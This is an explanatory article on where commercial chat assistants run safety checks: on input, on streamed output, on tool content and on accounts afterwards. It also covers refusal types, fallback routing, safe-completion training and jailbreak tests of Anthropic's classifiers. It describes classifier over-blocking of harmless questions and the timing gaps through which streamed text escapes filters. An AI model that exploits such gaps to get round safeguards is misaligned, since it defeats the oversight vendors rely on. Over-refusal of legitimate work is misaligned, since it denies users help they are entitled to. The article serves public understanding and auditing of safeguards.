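# Do commercial chat assistants screen inputs as well as outputs, and how can vendors' accounts be checked?

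## At what points can a hosted assistant check a message?

A hosted assistant is a chat service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, whose model runs on the vendor's servers. Users type into an app or web page and see only what the vendor sends back. In between, vendors run automated safety checks, typically using moderation classifiers. These are separate from the model that writes the reply, and they score text for policy violations and can trigger a block. An input check scores text before the main model processes it, and an output check scores the text that model generates. Vendors also give the main model written instructions and train it to decline some requests, but those safeguards work by shaping the reply itself.

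Vendors publish only partial accounts of which checks they run and when. The same classifier, making the same mistakes, affects the user quite differently depending on when it runs.

### The path of one message

A chemistry student revising for a lab-safety quiz might ask why nobody should mix household bleach with an ammonia cleaner. Bleach bottles carry the same warning, but a good answer names a toxic gas and the two products that produce it when mixed, and a crude filter could wrongly flag the question as a request to make a poison.

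The app sends the question to the vendor's server. The server puts the system prompt (the vendor's or developer's instructions to the model) in front of it and adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model keeps no memory of earlier requests. The model reads all of this, then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The server can deliver those tokens in two ways. According to OpenAI's guide for developers who use its programming interface (API), the server by default waits for the entire output and sends it in one response. With streaming, it sends the beginning while the model is still generating the rest, which is why replies in a chat app appear a few words at a time.

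A vendor can run checks at one or more of five points along this path: before the model writes anything, on batches of tokens while it writes, on the complete reply before delivery, on the files and search results the model reads, and after the student has the answer. Much of the detail below comes from cloud hosts, which rent models to developers, so it shows what a vendor could do with a message but does not establish what ChatGPT or Claude does.

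### Before the model writes

An input check works on finished text. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba and Wataoka, 2026) contrasts this with moderating streamed replies, where the classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete.

Checking the input also saves computation, since a blocked request needs no reply. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through its Bedrock service, with optional filters called Guardrails. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of the checks. Guardrails first evaluates the input against all of the developer's policies in parallel. If the input violates any of them, the service returns a preset message and discards the model's output. The service evaluates the response only if the input passes. A student whose question failed the input check would see only the preset message, not an answer about bleach.

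The weakness is that the classifier can use only the request. The student and a would-be poisoner might type nearly the same sentence, and the classifier may block both, even if the model would have answered each with a warning.

The model can also start before an input check finishes. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools), input checks run alongside the model by default. This saves time, but the model may already have used tokens or run a tool by the time a message fails the check. Developers can make the model wait instead, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent before the check finishes would be too costly or risky. The word "input" in a vendor's account therefore identifies the text a check examines, but doesn't indicate whether the model had begun to write.

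### While the model writes

While the assistant is generating a reply, a check can run on each new batch of tokens, and the vendor has to choose whether to hold the batch until the check finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Bedrock. In the default, synchronous mode, Guardrails holds each batch until it passes a scan, and text held this way is called buffered output. In asynchronous mode, batches go to the user immediately while the scan runs in the background, and the service blocks later batches if the scan flags any content.

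The batches can be very small. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. The first 50 characters of the student's answer might be "Bleach and ammonia react to form chloramine gas, w", which could pass for the start of a recipe. The model has not yet written the rest of the sentence, which warns that the gas injures the lungs and that the bottles belong on separate shelves. Larger batches mean fewer checks and more context for each, but the text reaches the screen in larger chunks.

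In *Streaming API responses*, OpenAI warns developers that partial replies may be harder to evaluate. Kavumba and Wataoka's results give a rough idea of how much harder. They sampled continuations of unfinished replies and used them to train a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict whether a reply will turn harmful. The larger version's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts caught, was 88.2 out of 100 on input moderation and 81.9 on streamed output. An earlier streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard, showed nearly the same gap, scoring 86.7 and 80.4. The two tasks use different test sets, so the gap is suggestive at most.

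With synchronous checks, the student sees nothing if the filter blocks the first batch, and three harmless fragments if it blocks the fourth. With asynchronous checks, the text runs past the offending words before it stops. Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter for its Azure cloud in November 2023. According to a mirror site's copy of its content streaming guide, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. A full answer about bleach could easily be shorter than that, so the student might read all of it before the block arrived.

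The app then has to handle the text already on the screen. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* guide tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it. In an app that follows this advice, the student would see an answer appear and then vanish.

### On the complete reply

A vendor can avoid judging fragments by checking the reply only after the model has finished it. The check then covers the whole reply, including any part that makes it a warning. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which proposes token-by-token monitoring as an alternative, describes the drawbacks of waiting. If the server streams the reply in the meantime, the user reads harmful text before the vendor withdraws it. If the server holds the reply back, the user sees nothing until both the reply and the check are finished.

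When its systems suspect a policy violation, OpenAI may delay streaming a reply to some users while it runs additional checks. If the reply passes, streaming begins. If it fails, none of the reply appears. In June 2026, OpenAI described the notices that users see in Codex, its coding assistant, and planned the same ones for ChatGPT. Users first see a notice that additional safety checks are running and can take extra time. Then either the response continues or the words "This content can't be shown" appear.

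### On files, search results and actions

If the student attaches a lab handout, or the assistant searches the web and opens a manufacturer's safety sheet, the model reads text that the student did not write. A check on the typed question misses that text, and a check on the final reply comes after the model has acted on it. This gap matters most when somebody has planted instructions in a document to steer the model.

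Microsoft lists four points at which developers on its Foundry platform can place a check: the user's input, the call that an agent proposes to send to a tool, the content that the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and apply only to agents. In Microsoft's example, a model with a strict violence filter runs inside an agent with a looser filter and no tool checks. The agent's settings override the model's entirely, so the service scans the user's question and the final reply at the looser level and does not scan the tool calls or the content the tools return. Two products built on the same model can therefore check the same message at different points.

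If a tool check wrongly flagged the safety sheet, the student might see the assistant start a search and then see a block, though nothing in the original question would explain it.

### After delivery

In offline review, the vendor analyses conversations after it has delivered the reply. This adds no delay and can cover a whole conversation, or months of them. The vendor cannot take back an answer, so it acts against the account instead. For OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking abilities, its *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access while the company reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI's general page about safety checks describes a slower escalation for GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days.

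The student would get a normal answer that evening, and a single misread question would probably change nothing. But if OpenAI's systems have recently marked a high volume of an account's requests as risky in cybersecurity or biology, the extra checks can run for a while on every request from that account, whatever its subject. Last week's messages can therefore cause a block or a delay.

### What early and late checks cost

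Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and the AI interpretability company Goodfire, tested the effect of filter placement in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts on sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them without any filter, and people labelled the prompts and replies. The researchers then worked out what users would have seen with Microsoft's production filter on the input, on the response, or on both. They repeated the comparison with GPT-5's answers to 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, using a different filter, with language models as graders.

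| Where the filter sits | Useful replies, Microsoft's prompts | Harmful replies shown, Microsoft's prompts | Useful replies, ToxicChat | Harmful replies shown, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |

The response filter also blocked the fewest harmless prompts in both settings, which is the result that matters most to the chemistry student. Hu and colleagues suggest that a modern model already declines or safely handles most harmful requests, so a late filter only has to catch the rest, while an early filter blocks many requests that the model would have handled well.

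The 47.84% overstates the problem, though, because the benchmark is full of harmful prompts by design. A reply counts as useful if it is shown, harmless and relevant, and a refusal that engages with the prompt qualifies. When the input filter blocks a truly harmful prompt, the assistant gets no credit for a refusal that would have counted as useful. The figure therefore does not mean that half of ordinary questions would fail.

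In the harm columns, the input filter also did better than the response filter, even though the response filter checks the harmful text itself. Without a filter, 46 of the 1,250 replies were harmful. The response filter missed 30 of them, while only 16 harmful replies got through with the input filter alone. These counts are small, and Hu and colleagues note that both of their filters suit short, prompt-like text, so a filter built for long replies might do better.

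They also tried rewriting a flagged reply and checking it again, instead of blocking it. On Microsoft's prompts, this raised the share of useful replies to 95.04% while letting through the same 30 harmful ones. A student whose answer was rewritten would see a slightly vaguer paragraph about bleach, perhaps with no sign that a filter had flagged the original.

### What a block tells an outsider

A refusal notice with no text before it (a pre-output refusal) can arise in at least three ways. An input check may have blocked the message before the model started. An input check running alongside the model may have flagged the message before any text was sent. Or the model may have written a complete answer, which the server held back and an output check then blocked. The user sees the same thing in all three cases. A reply that breaks off partway (a mid-stream refusal) shows that the model had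 started generating, but a slow input check could still have caused the refusal.

Billing gives developers another weak clue to where a message was stopped. AWS charges only for the filter when Guardrails blocks an input, but for both the filter and the model when it blocks a response. On Azure, according to the mirrored guide, developers pay for evaluating the prompt if it is filtered, and for the prompt and any tokens already generated if the filter cuts off the reply. In June 2026 Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that arrived before any output. By November it was charging for such refusals in three categories, including biological harm, to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. If the classifier put the bleach question in that category, the developer would be charged even though the model had written nothing, so an auditor could not treat the charge as proof of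 output.

Users may not be able to tell from the wording of a block what caused it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier refusals, errors from failed input validation and refusals that the model writes itself, but an app can show all three as some version of "I can't help with that". OpenAI says that its safety notices do not by themselves mean that it has found a violation.

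A normal answer doesn't prove that nothing was flagged, either. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the filter takes no action and only reports its finding in a trace for the developer. The student would read the whole answer about bleach, and the flag would appear only in the trace.

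## How do system-prompt instructions, trained refusals and moderation classifiers differ?

Suppose a company builds an algebra tutor on a commercial model, and a student asks it the bleach question. The tutor replies, "I can't help with that." The company may have written "discuss only mathematics" in its system prompt. Training may have made the model likely to decline anything that resembles a recipe for poison. Or a moderation classifier may have blocked the message, regardless of what the model would have written.

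### Shaping a reply and stopping one

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The server picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The whole reply, y, is therefore a random draw:

y ~ p(y | s, x)

Here, s is the system prompt, x is the user's message and the earlier conversation, and the vertical bar means "given". The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

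A system prompt changes s but not the weights. Putting "discuss only mathematics" before the conversation makes the model more likely to decline the bleach question. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says this kind of instruction can help constrain the topic and tone of a reply, which makes undesired content less likely. If the instruction raised the chance of a decline from 2% to 95% (invented figures), one student in twenty would still get an answer about chloramine.

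A trained refusal comes from the model's weights. During training, the vendor adjusts them until the model is likely to decline certain requests under almost any system prompt, even if no rule in the conversation covers those requests. The model still generates the refusal as tokens, like any other reply.

In practice, system-prompt instructions and trained refusals are hard to distinguish, because a model obeys its system prompt largely because it was trained to. OpenAI trains its models to rank system and developer instructions above the user's, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of automated attempts by a simulated user to override higher-ranking instructions. A firm refusal from the algebra tutor could come as much from that training as from the company's one-line instruction.

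A classifier works differently. It computes a score, c, and the server compares the score with a threshold, t:

block if c > t

The classifier can score the message, the reply, or the reply in the context of the message. If the score is over the threshold, the server takes an action the vendor chose in advance, such as sending a notice, cutting off the reply or passing the request to a fallback model. This action does not depend on the probabilities p(y | s, x), so it prevents the model from answering the bleach question even if the model would have given a sound safety warning every time. If the score is under the threshold, the classifier does not affect the reply's wording.

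The classifier is usually a trained model too, and some classifiers read the main model's internal activations instead of its text. Unlike the main model, the classifier writes none of the reply. A vendor can also change its threshold without retraining, so an assistant may suddenly become stricter while the model behind it stays the same.

### Choosing a threshold

Take six messages about household chemicals, with invented scores from an imaginary classifier.

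| Message | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for help poisoning a neighbour | Yes | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Request for a toxic gas "as a prank" | Yes | 0.83 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The student's bleach question | No | 0.74 | Passed | Blocked |
| Novelist's question about a poisoning scene | No | 0.61 | Passed | Blocked |
| Vague question from somebody with a grudge | Yes | 0.55 | Passed | Blocked |
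| Question about a wine stain | No | 0.04 | Passed | Passed |

At 0.8 the classifier misses one harmful message and blocks nothing harmless. At 0.5 it catches all three harmful messages but also blocks the student and the novelist. No threshold gets all six right, because two harmless messages score higher than a harmful one. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To make fewer mistakes overall, the vendor needs a better classifier or more information, such as the model's reply.

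The trade-off between catching harmful messages and blocking harmless ones gets worse when harmful messages are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block 9,990. Despite these low error rates, more than nine in ten blocked messages would be harmless.

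Anthropic's developer documentation hints at how its error rates vary by subject. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals before any output in only three categories, those where it measures "low volumes of false positives". Cyber harm and the catch-all category of general harms aren't among them. That suggests that the cyber classifier stops more legitimate work, though low volumes don't establish a low error rate, because a category that few people ask about will produce few false positives even with a poor classifier. Anthropic also sets its safeguards separately for each model and policy category, so a question blocked on one Claude model may be allowed on another.

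### What a refusal looks like to a developer

For developers who build on Claude, Anthropic lists the ways in which its API currently handles refusals:

| Refusal type | What the developer's software receives | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming classifier refusal | A response with the stop reason "refusal" | During streaming, when content violates Anthropic's policies |
| Input or copyright validation | An error with code 400 | When the input fails a validation check |
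| Refusal written by the model | Ordinary text | When the model itself declines |

The stop reason is a field that records why a reply ended. Code 400 is the standard web code for a request the server won't accept. A classifier refusal arrives with code 200, which means success, and Anthropic warns that software that checks only for errors will miss it. On recent models the response also names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and includes a short explanation in plain English. Anthropic tells developers not to build software that depends on the explanation's wording, because the wording can change.

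The table has no row for the system prompt. If the algebra tutor declines because of the company's instruction, the developer gets ordinary text, as with a trained refusal. A developer can therefore use the table to tell a classifier's block from a reply that the model wrote, but not to tell whether the model declined because of an instruction or its training.

The student sees only what the app displays, and Anthropic advises developers to write their own friendly message for refusals. A programmer can type an apology, a first-person "I" or a mention of safety into a template, so the student can't tell from the tutor's "I can't help with that" which layer acted.

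More than one layer can act on the same message. Developers can ask Anthropic's API to retry a blocked request on a fallback model. If that model answers, the student sees a normal reply even though a classifier blocked the first attempt. If it refuses, the student sees the refusal as ordinary text, written by a model the company may not have chosen. The API response records the switch, but the app doesn't have to show it.

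Anthropic's wording does not always keep these mechanisms distinct. *Stop reasons*, written for developers who build agents, describes the "refusal" stop reason as the simplest way to detect "when the model declines a request". According to the table above, that value means a classifier intervened, while a refusal written by the model itself would arrive as plain text. So when a vendor says that "the model refused", the phrase alone doesn't establish which mechanism was at work.

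### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025 OpenAI trained its models to judge the request and either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but one read like a technical exercise and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the technical version in full and refused the other.

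With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that training now focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request should be answered. When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give specifications, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for a supplier.

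In the first of two training stages, OpenAI puts its written safety policy before a prompt and has a reasoning model work out a suitable answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, with the policy text removed. This training changes the model's weights so that it can apply the policy without having the text in its prompt. The examples teach it to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

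In the second stage the model writes replies, and two scoring models grade each one from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

With invented scores, a complete recipe for a poison would get a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but of little use, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An explanation of why the two cleaners are dangerous together, with advice on storing them, might get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This rule therefore favors the most useful reply that stays within the policy. Minor violations get a safety score between 0 and 1, which lowers the reward without reducing it to zero.

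OpenAI rewrote part of the policy to match. The rule on wrongdoing used to depend on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions, but it now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may therefore describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not in usable detail. If a user states a clear intention to hurt somebody, the model should still refuse under the policy, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

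Safe-completion training relies on models that score replies before release to shape the chat model's weights. OpenAI calls this training "output-centric," but it doesn't imply that anything scans the finished reply when a student uses ChatGPT.

### How strong is the evidence for safe completions?

Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they published the paper, tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than o3's.

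GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the researchers also trained a pair of smaller models meant to differ only in that training. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent but made little difference on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's 10-point gain over o3 on malicious prompts may therefore come mostly from its other improvements.

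Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives hard refusals the lowest score and gives higher scores to responses that offer safety information or a constructive alternative. A model that explains its refusals will therefore score higher than one that doesn't, even if it reveals no more harmful information.

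Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's in 32%. In the controlled pair, they also favoured safe completions on helpfulness, by 53% to 30%, and rated the two models about equally safe, at 90% and 87%. The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, because people rather than OpenAI's automated graders judged the answers and both models were of the same generation.

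The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### How OpenAI trains its later models

OpenAI appears to have kept the approach. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2, released that December, as largely the same as those for GPT-5. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 has a chapter called "Safe Completions" and uses the "safe completion rate" as its main safety metric.

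The name of that measure is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure counts replies and actions that OpenAI's policies don't disallow, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In the earlier card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a similar test the plainer label "not_unsafe". OpenAI separately reports in the Astra card that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. That fits training that rewards helpfulness, but neither measure confirms that OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

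Models are also still trained to refuse some requests outright. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted the system card for the next release, in which OpenAI reported that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to such tricks.

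Astra's training also makes its refusals depend on who is asking. The model can decline a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, and it applies age-specific boundaries to users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18. Two people could therefore send Astra the same sentence and get different results. From outside, a refusal written by the model would look much like a filter switched on for one account. The model must receive the information about the user somehow, and text added to the prompt would be an obvious route. In that case, the refusal would result partly from an instruction and partly from training.

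OpenAI runs the main safety evaluations in the Astra card without system-level safeguards. According to the card, classifiers and other protections in production make harmful help much harder to obtain. ChatGPT users see only the combined system, so a published refusal rate for the model alone doesn't predict how often they will see a refusal. They also can't work out the model's own refusal rate by counting refusals in the app.

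The shift towards judging answers extends beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more constructive, describes growing research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer replies that comply with policy and help the user more, though without an explicit formula like OpenAI's.

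### OpenAI's public Moderation API

OpenAI also offers developers a free moderation endpoint, usually called the Moderation API. Developers send it text or images, it returns scores, and the developers decide whether to block anything. They can check users' messages, the model's replies, both or neither. *Safety best practices* suggests building a custom filter as an alternative.

For each item, OpenAI returns an overall yes-or-no value called "flagged", plus a yes-or-no value and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subcategories such as threats and content involving minors. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text. An image sent without text scores 0 in those seven regardless of its content, so a zero can mean that the model didn't check the image for that category.

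Developers can use OpenAI's flag or set their own score thresholds, as in the six-message example. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating. If an upgrade raised the bleach question's score from 0.45 to 0.55, an app with a threshold of 0.5 would start blocking it without any change to the app or the question.

Developers once needed a separate call to get moderation scores. They can now request them in the same call that generates a reply, and OpenAI returns one set for the input and one for the output. The scores don't block anything, so the model replies as normal even when the input scores badly. If the app streams the reply, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, by which time the user may have read all of it. A developer who wants to check the input before the model replies has to call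 the moderation endpoint first and wait for the result.

A high output score also does not prove that the model misbehaved. OpenAI cautions that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. A careful answer about why bleach and ammonia are dangerous could also be flagged. OpenAI therefore describes the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

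ChatGPT may run its messages through the same endpoint. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes training data for the endpoint's model that includes real-world text with identifying details removed, so some connection with live products is plausible. But training on such text doesn't show that the model screens live messages. Even if ChatGPT did use the same model, outsiders wouldn't know its thresholds or what happens when a message exceeds them, so auditing the endpoint shows only how the endpoint scores text.

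OpenAI also describes safeguards that go well beyond the public endpoint. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists, unspecified "automated systems" and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. *Path to Astra* describes system-level safety classifiers, including some that detect hacking from the model's activations, and further offline detection. The public endpoint has no category for hacking or biological weapons, the two subjects that OpenAI's extra checks target, although its "illicit" category may catch some of those requests.

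Developers who use the endpoint remain subject to OpenAI's own enforcement. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that the new scores don't stop a flagged input from running or protect a developer's account from penalties for things that the endpoint never classifies. That is one customer's reading, but it fits OpenAI's description of the service. The endpoint scores only the text and images that the developer sends. A developer could send it the bleach question and get scores near zero in every category, and ChatGPT might still delay the student's answer because of the account's earlier requests.

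## When does Anthropic say Claude's checks run?

Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page for app users, classifiers check every user request to Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, Claude's memory of earlier chats, and text from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A sentence in the chemistry student's lab handout could therefore trigger a block.

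"Every request" specifies which requests are checked, but not when. Anthropic tells developers that a classifier refusal can arrive before any output or mid-stream. A mid-stream refusal doesn't prove that a classifier read the reply, because the cause could also be a slow input check, or a file or search result that the model read after it began writing.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) comes closest to describing an output check on Fable 5. It describes smaller AI systems that detect when the model "is asked to perform a safeguarded biology task, or produce a harmful output". "Produce a harmful output" could refer to an output that Fable is writing or one that a user has requested. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* is clearer but covers an older model. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had classifiers that "monitor inputs and outputs"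 for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers all its products, says only that real-time safeguards "may block or limit certain outputs".

### Which models and subjects the checks cover

In late November 2026, Anthropic listed six models with classifiers that can decline a request: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Most refusals are labeled with one of five categories.

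| Category | What the request could do | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help somebody develop a competing AI model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply | Yes |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

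Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of these categories. The exception is reasoning extraction, which usually results from a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning. That request can be in a developer's system prompt or a tool description, so one such instruction in the algebra tutor could cause refusals whatever the student typed.

The consequences of a flag also depend on the model. As of October 2026, the Fable help page and its counterpart, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, gave these destinations for a flagged request in the company's own apps:

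| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Accounts differ | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

"Dual-use" means that something can be used for good or harm. Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, so "no fallback" doesn't mean that it answers every biology question. The accounts differ in one cell. Anthropic tells app users that attempts to extract Fable's reasoning fall back to Opus, but tells developers that this category has no recommended fallback. The apps and the API may behave differently.

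Anthropic says that classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and 5.5 and everything those models read, as it does for Fable. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the developer documentation shows only that they have classifiers that can decline requests. Customers using the same model may also be treated differently. Anthropic is refining the Opus safeguards partly by considering "account trust signals", and its verification programmes loosen some restrictions for approved security and life-science organisations.

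What the checks block has also changed quickly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally, and Anthropic had also dropped a plan, after protests, to degrade some answers without telling the user. Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks that summer, it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained the classifier. In August, it announced the update and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing.

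That 85% is a fall in the number of fallbacks, from a very high starting point, so it doesn't measure the share of remaining blocks that are mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that it still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. Different classifiers would have screened the student's bleach question in June and the same question in September, even though the student picked "Fable 5" both times.

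### What happens when a request falls back

Suppose a company's app sends the bleach question to Fable 5.1 through the API, and a classifier wrongly flags it as "bio". Unless the company has switched fallback on, the app receives the refusal and nothing else. If the company has switched it on, Anthropic describes a sequence that takes place within one API call:

1. The classifier declines the request and reports a category.
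2. The API selects another model, either Anthropic's recommendation for that category or the next on a list of up to three that the developer has named.
3. The second model receives the same request. If it declines too, the API tries the next one on the developer's list.
4. The API returns a single response, which contains an answer or, if every model has declined, the last refusal.

Only a classifier's decline starts this process. If Fable writes its own refusal, the student gets that refusal.

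The response records the switch in three places. A field called "model" gives the name of the model that answered. A "fallback" block marks where one model replaced the other and, in the November version, includes the category. A usage record lists every attempt with its token counts. In Anthropic's example, the entry for Fable 5 has 535 input tokens and no output tokens, and the entry for Opus 4.8 has 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. The lack of output tokens is consistent with a check stopping Fable 5 before it produced any output, but Anthropic writes this record itself.

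The first event in a streamed response contains the model's name, so if a request is blocked before any output, the API can't send that event until the fallback attempt starts. The time to first byte, the delay before any data arrives, therefore includes the declined attempt. If Fable's attempt took 0.4 seconds and Opus 5 then needed 0.8 seconds (invented figures), the student would wait 1.2 seconds and see what looked like one slow answer rather than a quick refusal followed by an answer.

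When a check blocks a streamed reply partway through, the text already on the screen stays there, a fallback block marks where the model changes, and the second model continues from the partial text. The student might read two sentences by Fable and three by Opus 5. If the app isn't streaming, the API drops Fable's partial text and Opus starts over. The reply then looks to the student as though the block came before any output, but a developer can tell that it didn't because the usage record still includes the tokens Fable wrote.

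After a fallback, the API records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it lasts for about an hour within one customer organisation. To recognise the conversation, the API stores a hash (a short code computed from the earlier messages) rather than the messages themselves. If the student next asks how to remove a wine stain, Opus 5 answers without Fable running. The response has no fallback block, because no model declined that turn, so the developer has to check the usage record, which has an entry for the fallback model and none for Fable.

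Anyone who tests the filter by repeating a conversation within the hour from the same organisation may be measuring the sticky routing rather than the classifier. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so the tester can't assume it will always apply.

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the app stays on that model for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back, but Anthropic warns that the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. If automatic switching is off, a block pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or picks another model.

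### What changed between June and November

Anthropic rewrote these rules within months of publishing them. In mid-June 2026, Anthropic described a narrower system than the one in its November documentation.

| | 16 June 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 | Six models |
| Named categories | Four | Five, with general harms added |
| Refusal before any output | Free | Charged for bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction |
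| Counts against the customer's rate limit | No | Yes |
| Choice of fallback model | Developer names it | Developer names it or accepts Anthropic's choice |
| Sticky routing | Non-streamed requests only | All requests |

By November, even an unbilled refusal counted towards a customer's rate limit, which caps how much they can send in a given period. The October help pages already listed the new charges and justified them with false-positive rates "as of September 2026", so the change probably came in late summer or early autumn.

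Anthropic still charges for the input and the output already sent when a refusal comes mid-stream. If a fallback follows, the customer pays for the second model's attempt, and also for the first if it was refused mid-stream or in a charged category. A model normally saves its processing of a long conversation for reuse, but a new model can't use that saved work, so Anthropic credits the customer for the repeated processing. It gives no such credit for refusals by Haiku 5.5, which also has no automatic fallback on the server.

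A description of Claude's refusals from June is therefore wrong in several details by November.

### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic has published more about how it developed its classifiers than about which version runs on which model. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The "constitution" is a list of allowed and disallowed kinds of content. In Anthropic's example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude used the list to generate many artificial prompts and replies, and the researchers trained both classifiers on them.

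Anthropic then tried 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and wasn't statistically significant.

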